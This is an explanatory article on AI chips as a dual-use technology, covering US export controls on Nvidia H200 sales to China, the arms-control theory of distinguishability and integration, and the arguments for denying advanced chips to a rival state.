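# AI compute as a dual-use technology and the problem of governing data centres inside a rival state

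## AI chips, data centres and the export rules that apply to them

AI compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The same chip can run a shop's customer-service chatbot or sort satellite photographs for an army without modification, so AI compute is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Governments have restricted trade in dual-use goods for decades, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. The American company Nvidia designs the best known of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. An exporting country has difficulty governing the use of chips after delivery because it cannot enter the data centres that house them.

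### What the chips do

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To answer a question, a computer turns it into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. The calculations are simple and mostly independent of one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them in turn. Graphics processors (GPUs) already worked this way, because drawing the pixels of a video game is a similar job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the present era of AI to about 2010–2012, when researchers began to train models on GPUs.

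For export policy, an AI chip is the data-centre descendant of those processors. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, distinguishes it from a gaming card by its massive parallel processing, special circuits for AI and high memory bandwidth. Bandwidth is the speed at which numbers travel between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units. It matters a lot because the chip does no work while it waits for a model's weights. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 trade dispute, is an AI chip in this sense.

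To train a model, software gives it a batch of examples, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every weight (parameter) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Inference means running the finished model without changing its weights. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token the model reads or writes.

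Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. One chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H200's peak, would need about 475 years. Ten thousand such chips would need two and a half weeks if they worked together without losing any efficiency.

During training, each chip handles part of the model or part of the data, and the chips must constantly exchange results, so one slow link leaves the others idle. Engineers therefore mount several chips in a server, stack the servers in racks and join the racks with very fast cables and switches, usually on one site with its own cooling and a large electricity supply. Inference requires less coordination between chips because separate copies of a model can run on separate groups of chips, each serving its own customers. Serving millions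 of users can take more computation in total than the original training run.

An H200 chip can be used for both training and inference. A state that already has a trained model, including one that anyone can download, needs chips only for inference to use it.

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy those, but chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, and a large cluster of them draws so much power that it is hard to hide. This is a good argument that governments can detect a cluster and estimate its size, but it does not show that they can tell what the cluster is computing. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that specialised military AI may pose major risks with only a small amount of compute.

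### Four powers over a data centre

Four parties have some control over a working data centre: the chips' manufacturer, their owner, the cloud operator that rents out remote access to them, and the state where the data centre is located. The owner and operator are often the same company, as with Amazon or Microsoft, but they can also be unrelated companies in different countries.

| | Inspect the data centre | Stop the chips | Refuse a customer |
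|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Only with the owner's consent | Generally not after the sale | When selling the chips |
| Owner | Yes | Yes, at the plug | Yes, by choosing who may use the chips |
| Cloud operator | Sees accounts and hours of use, less often the work itself | Can close an account | Yes, at any time |
| Host state | Yes, by law or by force | Yes, through the courts, the police or the grid | Yes, by order to the owner or operator |

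The maker's position is the weakest. Nvidia has software that can indicate which country some of its newer chips are running in. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology in California, reports Nvidia's assurance that this software does not give the company a kill switch, a means of disabling a chip remotely. The chips have no internet connection of their own, and CSIS notes that many data centres sit behind firewalls and some have no outside connection at all. The maker keeps some indirect influence after the sale because the buyer will probably want repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips.

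A cloud operator has far more continuous control. It meters every customer for billing and, as Tang and Tran put it, can in principle adjust or revoke access in real time. Metering records how many chips an account has used and for how long, but it is harder to find out who is behind the account, and harder still to work out what the job was for. Tang and Tran cite reports of actors linked to China who rented through intermediaries to hide their identity.

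The host state can override all the other parties. If it is friendly, the exporting government can ask local officials to visit the site or a local court to order the release of records. A rival state will not help in this way, and it can use the same powers against the exporting government by barring foreign inspectors, ordering an owner to take the army as a customer, or forbidding the operator to disclose information.

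The United States government holds none of the four positions in a data centre abroad, so it acts through companies under its jurisdiction. How much it can do depends on how many of the positions those companies fill. An American cloud company that runs a data centre in Malaysia is both owner and operator, so US officials can have an account there closed with a phone call or a subpoena. When a Chinese company buys Nvidia chips for its own data centre in China, the only American party is the chip maker, which loses most of its control once the chips have shipped. Tang and Tran call US leverage in that setting "inherently limited".

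The host state can also impose conditions before the chips arrive. Tang and Tran describe reports that Chinese authorities approve foreign chips selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also takes a minimum quantity of Chinese chips under a "70:30" ratio.

### How a US export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter must establish what the item is, where it is going, who will use it (the end user) and what for (the end use).

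The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies AI chips on its list of controlled goods mainly by "total processing performance", which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats an export licence application according to both the item and its destination. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. For the strongest chips, the policy towards that group is a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS expects to refuse. The alternative is case-by-case review, which has no default outcome. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved direct exports of the H200 to China into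 case-by-case review, subject to conditions. It did this by setting ceilings on memory bandwidth and on the performance score, the latter at 21,000. Chips above either ceiling stayed under the presumption of denial.

BIS checks end users by name and by ownership. It publishes an Entity List of foreign organisations that no one may supply with controlled goods without a licence, and it considers where a buyer's parent company is headquartered as well as the buyer's own address. When chips are rented out, the company that takes delivery may not be the one that uses them, so anyone applying to sell H200s to China must also list the remote customers there.

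End use is the hardest of the four to measure. A laboratory can test a chip's speed before export but not what the buyer will do with it two years later, so the rules consider what the exporter knew. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's guide *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), an exporter who ships a listed item without the required licence, or supplies a party on the Entity List, has broken the rules whatever he knew. The wider bans on helping with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence mostly depend on "knowledge", which since 1996 has included awareness of a "high probability" as well as certainty. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to a 140-million-dollar corporate penalty in BIS's first settlement based on that broader meaning. A seller who notices that a customer's data centre lacks the power supply to run the chips it has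 ordered is supposed to stop and ask why.

On paper, US export law applies inside China. The 2018 act covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. Morgan Lewis also describes General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from selling, storing, using or servicing an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. The "foreign direct product" rules extend to certain goods made wholly abroad with American technology. A Shanghai company that passed its H200s to an army laboratory in the same city without a US licence would therefore be breaking US law.

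American officials can enforce US export law by fining a company, prosecuting it, or cutting it off from further American goods. These penalties work mainly against firms with staff, money or suppliers within American reach, and they do not bring the chips back. According to Morgan Lewis, Chinese customers may not be free to sign a contract clause acknowledging that US export rules apply to them. CSIS judges that BIS lacks the staff and tools to follow chips through global supply chains. In practice, a licence for a data centre in China therefore relies heavily on the buyer's promises, and the buyer's main reason to keep them is the threat of getting no more chips. The strength of that threat depends on how much the buyer and the buyer's government still want the chips.

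### US policy from October 2022 to December 2026

The American rules on AI chips for China have changed almost every year, and not always in the same direction.

- On 7 October 2022 BIS released its first controls on advanced computing chips, together with controls on goods for supercomputers and chip-making.
- In October 2023 it extended them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and from 17 November exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters in China even if the company took delivery elsewhere.
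- In December 2024 it issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), along with additions to the Entity List.
- In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a tiered licensing system for the whole world.
- In May 2025, under President Trump, it announced that it would not enforce that rule.
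- In mid-2025, CSIS reports, the administration reversed an earlier restriction on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.
- In September 2025 BIS extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change in November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
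- Later in 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers.
- On 15 January 2026 BIS put the H200 under case-by-case review.
- On 31 May 2026 it confirmed, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the 2023 requirement for companies with headquarters in China still applied wherever they operated.
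- On 19 November 2026 a new rule took effect that, in the words of *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), addresses "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", and, as the law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, it also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

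Few of the AI chips that the United States has approved for export have so far reached Chinese data centres. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July 2026 the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, which also required Chinese import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

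According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped sending licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. By then, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

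The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. Nvidia reported 2.4 billion dollars of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be 4,000 dollars per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either most of those chips belong in another quarter's accounts or one of the numbers is wrong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any of those chips that went there under licence have already cleared American controls but still have to clear Chinese ones.

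## Whether AI compute is more dual-use than earlier technologies

A licence to sell chips to a Chinese data centre depends on a promise about how the buyer will use them. Exporters accept similar promises about lorries, chemicals and machine tools, which armies also use. People who want tighter controls on AI chips often argue that AI compute is more dual-use than those goods. It is not obvious what "more" means here, because almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and a yes-or-no definition cannot rank them.

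### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe replace the yes-or-no definition with two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely and deeply both the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

They judge distinguishability by four things: how different the military and civilian versions of a technology look, how differently they are made, whether users deploy them in different places and patterns, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship on all four counts. Its guns and armour are visible, shipyards build it by a special process, it sails with a navy, and nobody can convert a cargo ship into one in a few weeks.

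Integration depends on how many different uses a technology has and how much each additional unit costs, since cheaper technologies spread more widely. Vaynman and Volpe score it separately for military and civilian life because the two can differ greatly. Artillery, for example, has many military uses but few civilian ones besides avalanche control.

Each scale corresponds to a problem for two states trying to agree on a limit. When outsiders cannot tell military and civilian uses apart, they need better spying or on-site inspectors to detect cheating. When a technology is highly integrated, those inspectors learn about much more than they came to check. For example, if a treaty banned armed drones and let inspectors into civilian drone factories, they would also see the motors, batteries and production capacity behind many other drones. The inspectors' government could pass this information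 to its own manufacturers or to the people who choose bombing targets.

When a technology has low distinguishability and high integration, states need intrusive inspections to tell its military and civilian uses apart, but those inspections reveal too many secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". States facing only one of these problems can usually work round it. Warships are widespread but easy to recognise, so the naval powers of 1922 could limit them by treaty without inspections. The purpose of a nuclear plant is hard to judge from outside, but nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of the economy, so a government can admit inspectors without exposing much else.

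This theory is about agreements between states, whereas American export controls do not require China's agreement. But if Washington sells chips on condition that the Chinese army does not use them, it needs a way to tell military use from civilian use, and the most direct way is to send someone into the data centre.

### The record of arms control

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons since the industrial revolution. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed character over time, so the dataset has 29 cases, each scored high or low on distinguishability and on both kinds of integration.

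Sixteen cases are easy to distinguish and highly integrated, among them aircraft, artillery and armoured vehicles. States agreed to some limits on many of these, with either no inspections or inspections restricted to particular places and times. Another six cases are hard to distinguish but have a narrow role, at least in the armed forces, and states reached agreements on three of them: nuclear technology, chemical weapons and early biological weapons. The dead zone contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement that Vaynman and Volpe found there is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It has no verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

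These numbers are small, and in several cases the states had little reason to want a limit. Better evidence comes from two technologies that changed categories during the Cold War.

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Americans wanted to inspect civilian launch sites as well as military ones, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space launchers had become larger, still burned liquid fuel and stood on well-known open pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits in the SALT treaties.

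Space technology, by contrast, became more dual-use over time. The first satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could generally tell what each was for. By the late 1970s spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might expose sensitive American technology.

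Spy satellites also improved in those years, the Soviet Union caught up in missile numbers, and relations worsened after the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. But in June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were already stuck. Relations were the same in both sets of talks, so it is reasonable to think that the technology explains some of the difference in outcome.

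The theory fits chemicals and biotechnology less well. Vaynman and Volpe give both the same scores, judging that their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, their military use is narrow and their civilian use is widespread. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections of private factories, and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Vaynman and Volpe explain that by the 1990s chemical companies were used to close regulation and had few secrets left to protect, while biotechnology companies were guarding new discoveries. This is plausible, but it relies on a difference between the industries that the scores do not capture, and they introduced it after the outcomes were known. If this explanation is right, it counts against the prospects for inspecting AI, because AI companies also guard their discoveries closely.

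AI compute is not in the dataset. Vaynman and Volpe left out components, general enabling technologies and means of production because states have rarely tried to limit these by treaty. In an appendix, they give quick example scores for some of what they omitted, and rate semiconductors, high-performance computers and electricity as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Their prediction that arms control for AI will fail is therefore an extrapolation from technologies such as drones and satellites.

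### Where AI compute falls

The first three rows of this table follow Vaynman and Volpe's scores, and the last row applies their example scores for semiconductors and high-performance computers to AI compute.

| | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Limits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and space launchers since 1970 | High | Low | Low | US–Soviet treaties, at first without inspections |
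| Nuclear fuel technology | Low | Low | Low | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Low | Low | High | A treaty without verification |
| AI compute | Low | High | High | National export controls |

The low score for AI compute is easy to justify on three of the four tests of distinguishability. A military buyer and a shopping website can order identical chips in identical servers from the same production line, and converting them from one use to the other takes minutes. The fourth test, deployment, is a partial exception. An army may put its servers on a guarded base with no outside connection, which would be a clue to military use, but an unreliable one because banks also build guarded data centres and an army can rent space in a commercial one.

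High civilian integration is hard to dispute. The military score depends more on a judgement about the future, since armed forces could use AI for logistics, intelligence, planning and weapons but do not yet depend on it equally in all these areas. The cost of an extra unit can also be judged high or low, because a large cluster costs billions of dollars but a customer can rent a single chip by the hour.

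The disclosure problem would be severe in a data centre. Inspectors who could see what the chips were computing might also see customers' records and the weights of commercial models, which a competitor could copy and run. A commercial data centre may handle work for a hospital, a bank and a government ministry in the same hall. Chinese and American operators would each have good reason to refuse inspectors from the other country, even if they had no military customers.

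For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of possession. Klyman and Piliero (2024) recommend something similar in *AI and the A-bomb*, citing the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations. Other governments can sometimes observe behaviour without entering a building, but they see a violation only after it has happened. Such limits therefore do little to reassure a government worried that its own chips will help to design a rival's weapons.

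### Enriched uranium and loaded software

People who write about AI compute often compare it with nuclear material, but they disagree about whether peaceful and military uses are easier to tell apart in nuclear technology than in AI. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has clear lines between the two uses and that AI has none. Vaynman and Volpe rate the two uses as hard to distinguish in both technologies. Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify whether the observer is inside or outside the facility. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks much like one that enriches it for bombs from the outside, but an inspector inside can measure the difference.

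Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Most modern power reactors need fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

The gap between reactor fuel and bomb material is much smaller in effort than in percentages. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. If a plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent of uranium-235 in its waste, producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 193 units, of which about 143 are used to reach 4 per cent. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done roughly three-quarters of the work of making bomb material. This supports Vaynman and Volpe's view that a civilian nuclear programme can turn military quickly.

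Enrichment is a physical property of uranium, so inspectors can check it with a radiation detector or by sending a sample to a laboratory. They can also detect missing uranium by comparing the amounts that enter and leave a plant. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the White House that checking a centrifuge plant would involve measuring the electricity and uranium that went in and the enriched and depleted uranium that came out.

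Nuclear material that can be used in weapons also has other uses. Some research and naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero also go too far in saying that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, since some countries do it to manage nuclear waste or make reactor fuel. Even so, most civilian power programmes never need uranium enriched to anywhere near 90 per cent, so an inspector who finds it has a clear reason to ask what it is for.

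A data centre has no such threshold. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of the previous section's hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sending them over a 100-gigabit-a-second connection would take 16 seconds, although loading them onto the chips and starting the software would take somewhat longer. An operator could stop a translation service, run a model that finds warships in satellite images overnight, and restore the translation service the next morning.

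A data centre could switch from running a military model to running a translation model without any change to its chips, cables or cooling system. The translation model would overwrite the military one in the chips' memory, and nothing about the chips would show which jobs they had done. The operator's computers might keep a log, but the operator could edit or delete it. An accountant could add up the hours that the chips worked, as a nuclear inspector adds up uranium, but the total would not show whether those hours went to drug research or weapons research.

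Even an inspector who could see the software could not always tell whether its use was civilian or military. A model that finds ships in satellite images can serve an insurer, a coastguard or a navy without any change to its weights. The inspector would have to find out who receives the results and what they do with them, and that information may never be in the data centre.

Uranium and AI compute both score "low" in the table, but inspectors can largely solve the detection problem for uranium once they are inside the plant. With AI compute, much of the problem would remain even after they got inside.

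### The same chip in different countries

In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kot (2025) argues that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology. The United States worries much less about advanced chips in Taiwan than about the same chips in China.

Kot starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's effort to make itself safer makes another feel less safe. A government that cannot tell whether a rival's technology is for civilian or military use may assume it is military and try to hold the rival back. Kot adds that it is harder to tell the more a country's private companies have to serve the state's aims, because a company that cannot refuse the state cannot credibly promise to keep its chips from the army. It is also harder the more the country's civilian and defence industries share technology,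 factories and people.

In China the second feature is official policy. The policy, called military-civil fusion, aims to join the civilian and defence industries so that each can use the other's technology. As early as 1956, Mao Zedong told planners that defence factories should also be able to make civilian goods. Under Deng Xiaoping, who wanted economic growth and saw less danger of war, many of these factories switched to civilian goods, and by the end of the 1990s more than 80 per cent of the defence sector's output was civilian. Chinese leaders then became more interested in using civilian technology for defence. The Gulf War of 1991 had convinced them that they needed high-technology forces, and by the 2000s civilian companies were ahead of the defence industry in much of that technology.

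Hu Jintao used the phrase "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2016, and in January 2017 the Chinese government set up a central commission to run it. Among other things, the policy opened military contracts to private companies, and some of the army's AI suppliers are now private. Officials have used the name less since the late 2010s and tend to speak of an "integrated national strategic system" instead.

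The relationship between companies and the state has also changed under Xi. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The government has encouraged private companies to set up Communist Party cells, and state bodies have bought "golden shares" in subsidiaries of some technology companies. These stakes can be as small as 1 per cent but may carry a board seat and a veto.

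Military-civil fusion is better evidence of what the Chinese government wants and may legally demand than of how much technology actually passes between companies and the military. A law that lets the state demand help does not show that a particular company has passed its chips to the army. Kot cites official figures from 2016 that put the share of relevant civilian companies taking part in military development and production at under 3.5 per cent, though the share has probably risen since.

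American technology companies also have close ties to their country's armed forces. Kot cites scholars who think public and private institutions are more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in Chinese, and Chinese planners have studied the American system as a model. An observer in Beijing could reasonably apply the same test to an American data centre and find it just as hard to tell whether its use is civilian or military.

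### American controls since the Korean War

Kot tests the argument by process tracing, which means following a sequence of decisions to see whether the supposed cause influenced each one. If the argument is right, American controls will tighten as officials come to see China's companies as closer to its state and its army.

Under Mao, the state ran the economy, and the United States banned nearly all trade with China from the Korean War until 1971. In the 1980s Washington relaxed its controls and even sold China some military equipment, because it wanted a stronger China to counterbalance the Soviet Union. Whether a buyer was civilian hardly mattered while the United States was willing to help the Chinese army directly.

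The dual-use problem began to matter after 1989, when the United States imposed an arms embargo on China over the killings around Tiananmen Square but wanted to keep selling it commercial technology. American officials decided to distinguish between civilian and military end users, and in the 1990s they applied this distinction to supercomputers among other goods. China's economic reforms, which gave companies more independence, made the distinction seem workable. A 2007 rule stated the general policy of approving sensitive exports for civilian use and refusing those that would contribute significantly to China's military. In 2020, about $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved dual-use technology under export control, and nearly 98 per cent of that trade took place without an individual licence.

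On Kot's account, the US government then gave up trying to separate safe Chinese buyers from dangerous ones. Kot collected the government's stated reasons for putting Chinese organisations on the Entity List and used a language model to sort them. The number listed for supporting military end uses rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025, an increase that made up about two-thirds of all Chinese additions. The rules of October 2022 went further and restricted advanced chips for all buyers in China.

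The sequence broadly fits the argument, but it is much less clear that distinguishability was the cause. The main difficulty, which Kot acknowledges, is that hostility could explain both the trade restrictions and the perceived lack of distinguishability. A government that fears a rival will restrict trade with it and will also be inclined to see every company there as an arm of the state. Separating the effects of hostility and distinguishability would require two periods with equal hostility but different degrees of distinguishability, and the history of one pair of countries may not contain them. Kot also works mainly from English-language sources and does not examine how China sees the United States.

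The Entity List figures have a further weakness. Kot uses them both as a sign that officials saw Chinese companies as inseparable from the army and as a measure of how strict the controls were, so the cause and the effect are partly measured with the same data.

The theory also fits the timing poorly in places. China had made the joint development of civilian and military technology a goal by 2000, yet the United States kept its relatively open policy for most of the next two decades. Kot argues that Western officials misread China because they expected it to become more liberal. That may be true, but it makes the theory more about American beliefs than about China's economy. Washington also relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, after Kot had finished the thesis. Commercial and diplomatic aims look like a better explanation for that change than Chinese companies having become visibly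 more independent of the state.

A government that wants to trade with a rival without arming it must decide how far to believe civilian buyers, and the answer depends partly on the rival's laws and institutions. This can explain why a chip in China causes more worry than the same chip in Taiwan. But the same problem arises with machine tools and drones, so it cannot show that AI compute is more dual-use than other goods.

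### More dual-use than what

Electricity is the hardest comparison for the claim that AI compute is uniquely dual-use. A power station supplies hospitals and tank factories through the same grid, and nobody can tell from the current how it will be used. Ordinary computers also serve civilian and military users in ways that are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe give electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers identical scores. Because the scores are only "high" or "low", they cannot be used to rank technologies within a group, but it is difficult to see how AI compute could be less distinguishable than electricity. It is certainly less integrated, since a modern army or economy could function for a while without AI but not without power.

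The concentrated supply of chips sets AI compute apart from electricity, which any state can generate. Klyman and Piliero see a similarity to nuclear technology, because both depend on scarce physical inputs. Scarcity makes AI compute easier to withhold, which people often confuse with being more dual-use.

Large clusters are also easier to find than many weapons programmes. Biological weapons programmes are especially hard to find because the organisms are microscopic, the equipment is common in the pharmaceutical industry, and most past programmes were small and hidden among ordinary medical research. By contrast, a cluster of 100,000 H200s would draw about 140 megawatts, including its servers and cooling, the output of a small power station. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, nevertheless warns against treating every chip as a security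 concern, and gives the example of American universities that held between 100 and 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for research.

Small clusters are harder to detect than large ones, and some military work needs only a small one. Two H200s have enough memory to hold the 200-gigabyte model in the earlier example. A server with eight of these chips could run several copies and would draw about as much power as a few electric kettles. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site capable of training a leading model, but they would not reveal such a server in a ministry basement.

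Whether AI compute is more dual-use than an earlier technology therefore depends on which technology it is compared with. It is more dual-use than long-range missiles, both in how widely it is used and in how hard it is to tell military from civilian use. It is also more dual-use than nuclear fuel technology, because armies and economies use it far more widely and inspectors have no physical measurement that would separate its military from its civilian use. Military and civilian biotechnology are about as hard to tell apart and at least as hard to inspect, so AI compute is more dual-use than biotechnology mainly because it has a wider range of possible military uses. AI compute is not more dual-use than electricity or ordinary computers in either respect.

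## The case for keeping advanced chips out of a rival state

A government that cannot tell whether a foreign data centre is doing commercial or military work can still refuse to supply chips to any data centre in that country. The United States continues to apply this policy to the strongest AI chips bound for China, though no longer to the H200.

Supporters of denial argue that more compute produces more capable AI, and that once chips are in a rival state, nobody outside can confine them to civilian work or take them back. The exporting country's last chance to control the chips is therefore at the border.

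### From compute to the border

China has plenty of data, engineers and factories, but it cannot yet make enough advanced chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes compute as one of the few inputs to AI that are both scarce and subject to supply chain controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that Chinese companies call their shortage of compute the critical bottleneck to their progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP) quotes the head of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek as saying that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Executives who want the bans lifted have some reason to exaggerate, but DeepSeek did train its best-known models largely on American chips.

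Laboratories also need chips after the first round of training. They use existing models to generate training data for new ones, and a finished model can often solve harder problems with more computation before answering. IFP therefore argues that a chip built for inference can help a rival develop leading models even if it is slow at training.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that nobody can separate Chinese buyers of H200s from the Chinese army. It cites dozens of army tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and procurement records that mention command and control, surveillance, battlefield decisions and fake media for psychological operations.

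These tenders are evidence of what the army wants from Chinese AI, but they do not show that it has used any particular company's chips. It may not need to use them, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models and the army can run them on its own servers. If DeepSeek bought H200s and used them to train and publish a better model, the army would benefit even if DeepSeek kept its promise about who uses the chips.

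Denial also appeals to people who doubt that the United States could punish a buyer for breaking its commitments. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* points out that the threat of refusing further sales is weak against a company that has just bought several hundred thousand chips. The threat would be stronger if BIS released chips in small batches, although it still could not recover chips already delivered.

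Members of both parties in Congress hold this view. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces a hearing on 3 December 2026 at which the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States, except people who stood to make money from the sales.

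The American Action Forum describes four bills before Congress in 2026. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which comes closest to keeping advanced chips out of China, would write limits on the strongest chips into law and require the government to verify that buyers do not support threatening military or surveillance work. If IAPS is right that nobody can verify this in China, the requirement would amount to a ban. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed, would require better tracking of chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the full House has passed, covers rented compute, and the MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips.

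### What H200 sales would add

The January 2026 rule lets a company sell China up to half as many of a given chip as it has sold to American customers. IAPS assumes that American customers had bought a little under two million Nvidia H200s and equivalent AMD chips, which puts the cap at about 890,000. It estimates that this many chips would raise China's total processing power to more than three and a half times its projected 2026 baseline.

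The 250 per cent figure depends heavily on the baseline and should not be read as growth in China's total compute. Adding 890,000 chips is a 250 per cent increase only if the baseline is equivalent to about 356,000 H200s. Chinese factories are thought to make roughly that much in one year, so the baseline seems to leave out most of the chips that Chinese companies already owned. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025. Many were much slower than an H200. If they averaged a third of its speed, they would equal about 1.5 million H200s, and the sales would add nearly 60 per cent. IAPS's own memo on the licensing rule refers to "doubling" China's access to compute. All of these would be large increases.

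IAPS also calculates that with 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek would match Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as it stood in March 2026. With 100,000, it could in theory serve over 800 million users a month. To match Colossus 2, DeepSeek would need almost a third of all the chips under the cap, but Washington reportedly allowed ByteDance and Tencent only 100,000 each.

If all ten approved Chinese buyers had the same allowance, American licences would cover up to a million chips, slightly more than IAPS's cap. Deliveries to the mainland have been far smaller. Several companies had about 10,000 chips each by November. If there were five such companies, they would have 50,000 in total, or 6 per cent of the cap. Chinese officials had said in July that they might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, according to a report cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China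 withholds import approval* (2026). They wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to favour Chinese chips for inference. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Since January 2026, Beijing has done more than Washington to keep H200s out of mainland data centres. Supporters of denial can reply that Beijing could change its mind at any time. If it released the 600,000 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, the mainland would receive about two-thirds of IAPS's figure of 890,000 chips at once, and the United States has already given up its chance to stop them.

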